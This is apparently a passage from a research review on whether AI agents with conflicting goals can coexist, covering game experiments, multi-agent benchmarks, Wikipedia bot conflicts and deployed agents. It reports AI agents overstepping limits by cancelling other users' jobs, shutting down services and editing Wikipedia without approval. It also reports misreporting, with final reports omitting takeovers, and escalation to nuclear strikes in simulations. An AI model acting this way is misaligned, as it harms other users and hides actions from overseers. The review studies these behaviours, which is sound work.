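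Across all eleven models, the share of runs that lasted the full 12 rounds was 73 per cent lower with a king than with equal power. When the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool, it was 87 per cent lower.

This looks like strong evidence that powerful agents take what weaker ones have, but a king that cared only about itself should have held back. Suppose the other three take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king that takes all of it gets 75/3 = 25 and ends the game. A king that takes $15 gets

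15/3 + 60/4 = 20

and finds the pool full again next round. If everyone continues like this, the king earns 240 over 12 rounds. It should empty the pool only in the last round, and in the best runs the GPT-4o and o3 kings did roughly that.

Most of the other kings therefore played badly, even by a purely selfish standard. Borah also asked six of the models in a written test whether taking the maximum now or harvesting sustainably would earn more over several rounds. They answered correctly at least 92 per cent of the time, yet most of them still ruined the pool when they were king. Two AI systems might likewise be able to calculate that peace would serve them better than war and still fail to act on it.

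### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used newer models and tasks closer to ordinary office work. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers each asked an agent to run a queue of jobs overnight, sharing a computing budget that was too small for all the jobs. Each user explained why their jobs mattered, and nobody gave the agents a common goal. The study compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Some teams could exchange messages and others could not. The study covered 77 scenarios in four environments, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement.

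The scores below are for the shared computing budget, as a percentage of the most valuable set of jobs that the budget allowed.

| Model | One coordinator | Team with messages | Silent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

The silent team is the closest of the three to neutral coexistence, and the coordinator is the closest to a merger of goals. The gap between them suggests that separation can cause very large losses. But in the teams that could talk, much of the loss came from inaction rather than fighting. When these teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the proportion of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 per cent. Agents also used part of the budget on jobs they never finished. Giving each agent a fixed share of the budget, the equivalent of a border, might have prevented some of this.

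In a simulated clinic, agents tried to get urgent patients into a full calendar. They could all read and write the same patient notes. Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81 per cent of patients when they couldn't send messages and about 70 per cent when they could. A visible record of what others have done may sometimes work better than messaging.

The computing environment also allowed something close to an attack. Any agent could cancel another user's running jobs and free part of the budget. The GPT and Qwen models killed or cut back other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. All the models had the same tools and faced the same scenarios, so most of this difference probably comes from how their developers trained them. (Sonnet 5 judged whether the other agent had consented, and the researchers didn't compare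 its judgments with people's.)

Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so group performance is a poor measure of whether agents leave each other alone.

Some intrusions may have been accidental. In a third environment, personal assistants put together a shared food order or a group booking, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model, some agent made a change that went against this request. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had it in view only about half to two thirds of the time. Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed Opus 5 runs with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. With this change, 73 per cent of the reruns succeeded, compared with 46 per cent without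 it. Neutral AI systems would need a similar safeguard to make sure they notice each other's limits before acting.

The users in these scenarios wanted different things, but there was usually a reasonable compromise. Fully incompatible goals may be more dangerous. Paliskara and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by Anthropic as evidence that conflict between agents with such goals can readily escalate into a turf war.

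### Crises between simulated states

Other researchers have had language models play national leaders. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. That year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario.

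Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied longer crises in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. The scenarios included a dispute over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and fear of a first strike. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the move was told it was an accident.

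The models sometimes made their attacks less violent, but they never chose any of the eight actions that were concessions of some kind. The mildest action any model chose was "Return to Start Line", which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Gemini deliberately started an all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident raised an already extreme choice to the maximum.

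Neutral agents do not need to make concessions, so the lack of concessions is not in itself a bad sign for neutral coexistence. It is more worrying that the models so rarely chose to stop.

Deadlines seem to have been an important trigger. In games without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. We would expect this from the repeated game in the first section, since fear of retaliation can't restrain an agent in the last round. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

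In one of these games, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign on the 19th. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack, partly because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it announced. GPT-5.2's earlier restraint was a poor guide to what it would do near the end, like the cable-maker's ten quiet years in the first section.

Threats also provoked escalation more often than compliance. Honest signals didn't reliably help either, because conflict sped up when both sides found each other credible. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but once a crisis approached nuclear war, it usually went further than it had said.

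Each game started from a dispute and ended with a winner, most often by a knockout. An agent that plays only to beat a single rival is in effect hostile (w = −1), so Payne's results are better evidence of how models behave in a contest than of how they would treat an agent they were not trying to defeat.

### Threats against a substitute

If some threats are unavoidable, agents could try to make them less destructive. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten something harmless instead of what it values. The agent responds to a threat against the surrogate goal exactly as it would to a threat against its real goal.

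Suppose the cable-maker demands a clay pit and threatens to wreck kilns worth 40 loads of tiles if the tile-maker refuses. Carrying out the threat would use up 10 units of the cable-maker's power. If the tile-maker gives in 70 per cent of the time, it loses an average of 0.3 × 40 = 12 loads to carried-out threats. Now suppose the tile-maker adopts the goal of preventing the cable-maker from wasting 10 units of its own power. The cable-maker can threaten to waste the power instead, and the tile-maker still gives in 70 per cent of the time. When the tile-maker refuses, the cable-maker wastes 10 units and the kilns survive. The tile-maker saves 12 loads on average, and the cable-maker is no worse off.

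The cable-maker has to believe that the tile-maker will respond to both threats in the same way. It also needs a reason to switch, since the two threats work equally well. The tile-maker could give it one by becoming slightly less willing to give in when its kilns are at stake. An indifferent cable-maker would then prefer the harmless threat, but a hostile one might still wreck the kilns because it wants the tile-maker to suffer.

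In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could respond in this way. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory and threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours if the owner refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the model gave in.

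They tried four methods:

- **A single prompt** explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on examples in which it answers the surrogate threat as it would have answered the real one.
- **Three separate steps** ask the model to detect a surrogate threat, then rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and finally respond to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals.
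- **Three steps with fine-tuning** also trains the model to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning and the three-step methods closely matched the model's ordinary responses, and the single prompt did much worse. The researchers also checked whether the agents had started to care about burning money when nobody made a threat. In 1,216 decisions without a threat, the three-step method changed how likely the models were to save the money by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned models. The single prompt changed it by slightly more than 5 points when models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 when they didn't.

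The experiment used models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and tested only the agent under threat. No second agent had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or which threat to make, so we don't know whether the method would work between two AI systems.

Even a perfect surrogate goal wouldn't produce neutral coexistence. In the example, the tile-maker still loses its clay pit 70 per cent of the time. The method also can't help if the cable-maker wants to demolish the kilns to clear the land, because wasting power wouldn't clear it.

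### Instructions, training and missing options

All this evidence has the same weakness, because an instruction is not a terminal goal. A model told to be selfish may be acting out a selfish character because its developers trained it to follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5 could identify an agent's assigned moral type from its behaviour with 89 per cent accuracy, so their agents did follow their roles. But in Gupta and colleagues' rich lake, the choice of model mattered far more than the assigned role.

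A model's response to threats can be only loosely related to its supposed goals. In early tests, Oesterheld and colleagues found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas, as much as to real ones. An agent that cared about an outcome for its own sake would have had no reason to pay to stop the pizzas. The researchers had to rewrite the prompts to keep the models from giving in to pointless threats.

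Training for helpfulness could also make the results too optimistic. Opus 5 never killed another agent's jobs without consent, but that may be because Anthropic trained it to be considerate. A system that only aimed to finish its own user's jobs might cancel as many of the other agents' jobs as it could. Role-play could make results too pessimistic, since a model that plays a leader in a nuclear crisis may draw on stories in which such crises escalate. So I would be cautious about using either result to predict how an indifferent AI system would behave.

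Several of the studies had copies of one model interact. Two copies are likely to interpret a situation the same way, which could help them settle on the same border but could also lead both to conclude that they should strike first. Payne's tournament is a partial exception, because most games matched models from different companies. The models' habits clashed, and GPT-5.2 mistook Claude's deliberate bluffing for poor self-control.

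Many experiments also leave out an option that matters for neutral coexistence. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, ran 570 simulations in which four copies of a model tried to survive for 13 turns. The agents used up power each turn and could draw more from a shared battery. They almost never gave power to each other, and they never attacked each other, but the simulation had no action for attacking. Agents could also take power from a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes, and some models did so up to 36 times in one simulation, even when they already had enough power to survive. The agents may have been peaceful more because they had no way to attack than because they were willing to leave each other alone.

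*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 Concordia Contest, whose organisers designed scenarios in which an agent does well only if it finds and uses opportunities for mutual gain. An agent that kept to itself would score badly. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, described in the section on bargaining, came closer to a fair test of neutral coexistence, because agents in its basic version could do nothing.

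### An experiment that could test neutral coexistence

A better test would start with goals that come from training. Researchers could take models from two developers and fine-tune each separately, on many different tasks, to make as much as possible of a single product. The models would not meet during training, so training would not reward either for helping or harming a rival.

The two agents would then share a plain, with the payoffs of the three-action game. In each round, an agent could run its own works, attack the other's or offer a joint project. The program would give these actions neutral names and treat running one's own works as the default. The game would have no winner, and after each round it would continue with probability δ, which serves as the discount factor. The researchers could vary δ and t, the payoff from a successful attack.

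Suppose an agent knows that its neighbour will ignore it until the agent attacks, and will then attack it in every later round. The table compares ignoring with attacking for three kinds of agent. Both value columns count only the agent's own output.

| t | δ | Value of ignoring | Value of attacking | Indifferent agent | Agent trained never to attack | Hostile agent (w = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
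| 2 | 0.2 | 3.75 | 2.25 | ignores | ignores | attacks |
| 5 | 0.9 | 30 | 14 | ignores | ignores | attacks |
| 5 | 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | attacks | ignores | attacks |

If agents stayed peaceful when t = 5 and δ = 0.2, their restraint would probably come from earlier training, because the product of t and δ alone would favour an attack. If they attacked when t = 2, they would be either hostile or afraid of being attacked. The researchers could distinguish hostility from fear by asking each agent to forecast its neighbour's next move, as Payne did. They could also offer each agent a secret chance to reduce its neighbour's output at a small loss to itself, which an indifferent agent would turn down.

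Further runs could apply the three tests of stability from the first section. To check the equilibrium condition, the researchers would replace one agent with a program that searches for the most profitable way to break the peace. They would damage one agent's works at random, without telling it the cause, to see whether the peace lasts despite false alarms. They would also upgrade one agent partway through, with and without warning its neighbour.

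Such an experiment would need many runs, since war might be rare. Even 59 independent runs without an attack would only rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a risk above 5 per cent per run. In a complex environment, that many runs could take a lot of computation. Paliskara and colleagues report that one pass through 74 of their scenarios with teams of Opus 5 agents processed about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A game with two agents and three actions would need far fewer tokens.

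## Deployed software agents with conflicting rules

Software agents with conflicting instructions already interact outside the laboratory. The longest record comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers run programs called bots that repair links, correct spelling and remove vandalism. The bots are not designed to oppose one another, but each will change a page if another bot's edit breaks its own rules.

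### Ten years of bots undoing each other's edits

In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia from its launch in 2001 to about 2010. They identified 1,549 bots and counted reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page. To find reverts, they computed a short code from an article's full text after every edit. When the code matched an earlier version's, they counted the edit as a revert of whoever had first changed that earlier version.

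| Language | Bots | Reverts of other bots, per bot | The same per 1,000 edits | Pairs of bots that reverted each other | Pairs of people that reverted each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 319 | 105 | 2 | 46% | 9% |
| French | 225 | 59 | 4 | 47% | 9% |
| Spanish | 204 | 72 | 3 | 53% | 9% |
| Japanese | 182 | 100 | 6 | 57% | 16% |
| German | 178 | 24 | 4 | 43% | 11% |
| Portuguese | 164 | 185 | 6 | 57% | 9% |
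| Chinese | 151 | 103 | 6 | 59% | 18% |
| Arabic | 132 | 162 | 11 | 60% | 8% |
| Hebrew | 124 | 84 | 6 | 59% | 13% |
| Czech | 122 | 59 | 5 | 57% | 10% |
| Hungarian | 116 | 67 | 4 | 54% | 11% |
| Persian | 106 | 64 | 5 | 50% | 16% |
| Romanian | 104 | 71 | 5 | 55% | 10% |

The fifth and sixth columns cover only pairs in which at least one member reverted the other. On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots 105 times on average, and human editors reverted other people about three times, but bots edit far more than people do. Per 1,000 edits, English bots reverted each other twice, compared with 79 times for people. Counting per edit instead of per bot also shrinks the gap between Portuguese and German bots from nearly eightfold to about 1.5-fold.

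Wikipedia bots were much more likely than people to reciprocate reverts, typically about a month apart, and some pairs kept reverting each other for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested this happened because volunteers ran their bots separately, with no formal way to coordinate them. Most of the reverts involved bots that maintained links between language editions, which had slightly different naming rules.

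### What the bots were doing

A revert shows that one bot restored an earlier text, but not why. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) presents a new dataset covering seven language editions up to the end of 2016, with 561,936 cases of one bot reverting another in an article. Half of these reverts undid an edit that was more than 62 days old, and in 93.9 per cent of cases the other bot never reverted back on the same article.

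That last figure is consistent with the table, where about half the pairs reverted each other, because the table counts a pair if each bot reverted the other anywhere in the encyclopedia. Two bots that both repair links in thousands of articles will sometimes undo each other's edits without ever reverting back and forth on the same page.

One supposed fight between bots concerned a page that redirected readers to the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the article's title, and a bot called Xqbot updated the redirect to point to the new title. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. The usual measure counts this as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot, but both bots were running the same code to do the same job, and the disagreement was between the editors over how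 to punctuate the title.

To classify the rest, Geiger and Halfaker used the short notes that bots leave with their edits. They wrote more than 60 text patterns, each matching one kind of task, and checked random samples by hand. Link maintenance of this sort accounted for 95.8 per cent of the reverts in articles. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that about 0.5 per cent were real conflicts, and at most 4 per cent. A later research review, reposted by HackerNoon as *The Role of Bots in Enhancing Wikipedia's Cooperation and Stability*, accepts that most of these encounters were routine.

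A bot's notes can mislead, since they describe what its developer meant it to do. One faulty bot deleted references while reporting that it was rescuing them. Halfaker also worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and both researchers were long-standing contributors. However, they published their data and code, and their main finding doesn't depend on the exact percentage. Even if real conflicts were eight times as common as they estimated, 96 per cent of the reverts would still not be conflicts.

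### How people settled the real disputes

One real conflict involved Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote links in a longer form than necessary. FrescoBot shortened the links every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form the next day. They made 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012, when someone raised the problem on a discussion page and a developer fixed it. The developers had never disagreed, and neither bot could detect that it was repeating its edits.

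A bug caused the most intense conflict. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies of dead web pages to Wikipedia references, but in July 2016 it removed parts of the references instead. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, put the missing parts back. The two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on one article. After several Wikipedia editors complained, CyberBot II's developer switched it off, found the bug and restarted the bot.

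In a third case, an administrator told Cydebot to move articles about Super Nintendo games to a category with a longer name, but forgot to update the page that RussBot relied on. RussBot moved the articles back and Cydebot moved them again, until RussBot's developer noticed and corrected the page.

Another dispute involving Mathbot did reflect a disagreement between people. Its lists linked to pages that Wikipedia's guidelines discourage linking to, and other bots kept "fixing" the links. Mathbot's developer considered the links useful and wanted the lists left alone. Dozens of people debated this for two months, writing 17,500 words. They eventually agreed that the lists in the encyclopedia would follow the guidelines, while Mathbot would keep separate lists on pages belonging to the mathematics volunteers. The conflicting rules could then coexist because they applied to separate pages,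 but people had to devise this arrangement for the bots.

Wikipedia's editors had already noticed and resolved every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. On English Wikipedia, a committee must approve each bot's task in advance, the operator must respond to complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions. The editors therefore act as a stronger third party that enforces the rules, as discussed in the section on unequal power.

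Sometimes changing the system worked better than settling disputes one at a time. In early 2013, many Wikipedia editions began taking their language links from a central database, Wikidata, so bots no longer had to maintain copies in every article. A bot called Addbot removed the old links from English Wikipedia, undoing 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days. By a simple count of reverts, this would be the worst bot fight on record, but Wikipedia's editors had approved the removals. Tsvetkova and colleagues believe the clashes they had observed ended with this change.

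These findings are encouraging for agents with conflicting rules, but they are weak evidence about agents with incompatible goals. Taha Yasseri, one of Tsvetkova's co-authors, points out in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* that the bots were not competing and all worked to improve the encyclopedia. Wikipedia also keeps every earlier version of a page, so no edit does permanent damage. The bots could not plan an attack, hide from an administrator or bargain over their own survival.

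### Malicious programs that remove their rivals

Some programs compete for a resource that only one of them can use at a time. Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by performing calculations that validate transactions. According to *Malicious cryptocurrency miners* (2019), criminals began infecting other people's computers to mine coins as early as 2009, and four new families of this malware appeared in 2017.

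When two malicious cryptocurrency miners infect the same computer, they share its processor, so each earns about half of what it would alone. Either can roughly double its income by shutting the other down, which takes very little computation. Many of these miners therefore search for rivals and remove them, and some also close the security hole they came through so that other programs can't use it.

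This is aggression without hostility, because the program gains only processor time from its rival's failure and would ignore a rival that used none. Like an agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, it takes a resource from a neighbour that has little chance to resist. The program that acts first wins, which is the first-strike advantage from the bargaining models. However, neither operator is likely to be ruined, since each can go on infecting other computers. The contest therefore resembles Hirshleifer's anarchy, in which fighting continues and no side disappears.

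The programs' developers wanted money and coded them to remove rivals, so the case shows what competition rewards rather than what a planning agent would choose. The computer's owner can also end the contest by deleting both programs, but has to find them first.

### AI agents on the same computer

Unlike a malicious miner, an AI coding agent has no instruction to remove other programs. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would do so anyway, using 17 models in three widely used coding tools, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. In each of 268 cases, another task was already using something the agent needed. The agent had the access to stop that task, but nobody had told it whose task it was or whether it could interfere.

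In 44.5 per cent of runs, the agent completed its own task and the existing task failed. One agent shut down a running AI service to free a graphics processor, and another cancelled a team's regular meeting to get the room. The rate ranged from 25.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2 per cent for Qwen3.8-Max, both running in Claude Code.

| What the two tasks both needed | Agent deliberately interfered | New task succeeded and old one failed |
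|---|---|---|
| A name or place only one can have, such as a booked room | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| A shared record that either can overwrite | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| Something the other task has locked or reserved | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Part of a fixed quota | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Capacity that both can use at a lower speed | 27.3% | 13.9% |

Agents interfered least when both tasks could continue at a lower speed. This fits the bargaining models, in which two sides have less reason to fight over a resource they can divide. However, the existing task could not negotiate or retaliate, so the agents were not bargaining.

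When agents explicitly recognised the conflict, they interfered in 68.5 per cent of runs, compared with 36.1 per cent when they didn't, so ignorance of the conflict doesn't explain most of the damage. An instruction to avoid affecting existing work only reduced the rate of successful takeovers to 38.2 per cent. In about a third of the deliberate takeovers that succeeded, the agent mentioned neither the conflict nor its own actions in its final report, which would make it harder for an administrator to step in.

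ClashBench is a stress test, and Xie and colleagues warn against treating its rates as the frequency of real incidents. In the "turf war" experiment mentioned in the previous section, the rivals were also agents and could fight back. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave several agents access to one computer system and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and that none knew at first that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing each other, the agents concluded that their rivals were sabotaging them on purpose and began to fight and shut down each other's processes.

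These agents mistook their rivals for hostile when the rivals were only following their own instructions. This is the false-alarm problem from the first section, and it arose because nobody had told the agents why their work kept changing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes more generally that current agents work well with agents they can treat as tools, but struggle to treat other agents as long-lived peers with their own goals.

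### AI agents in markets and on shared platforms

More products now bring different people's agents together. Paliskara and colleagues mention a DoorDash tool that lets several agents add food to one group order, and Slack channels where coding agents from different companies work alongside a team.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The agents negotiated without consulting the employees and agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets run only for research, Anthropic gave some people the stronger Opus 4.5 model and others the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12. People rated the deals equally fair whichever model had represented them. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant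 effect on prices.

A more capable agent can gain at a weaker one's expense without attacking it, and the weaker side may not notice. But these agents could not take goods by force, and if they failed to agree, both sides kept what they had. The market therefore shows that such agents can trade, but not whether they would leave each other alone if they could steal.

Agents on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, mostly ignored each other. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts from 184,909 active agents. In an earlier sample, *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that discussions went no deeper than four replies and that reciprocity, a measure of how often agents returned each other's attention, was only 4.1 per cent. This resembles neutral coexistence, but posting uses up little that other agents need except attention. Some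 accounts were less restrained in competing for attention. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes a spam campaign that published 4,999 posts in one minute.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that agents selectively enforced norms on each other without human moderators. It is hard to know how much of this behavior came from the agents themselves, because about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) stresses the need to separate human influence from what agents do independently.

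The same problem affects *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), in which six agents ran on two shared chat servers for two weeks. The agents passed unsafe practices to each other, and libellous claims spread among them. But people initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for instructions even when their owners had told them to act independently. Each agent also had its own virtual machine and storage, so they had little to compete for.

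OpenAI agents have since attempted to edit Wikipedia without the disclosure and approval it requires of bots, Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation*. Some of the edits were attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. Several agents left notes about their tasks in a public notepad, though the foundation found no sign that they then coordinated. English Wikipedia has also banned AI-generated articles, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). Editors ended the earlier bot disputes by contacting a known developer or blocking a registered account, and both are harder when an agent doesn't disclose who runs it.
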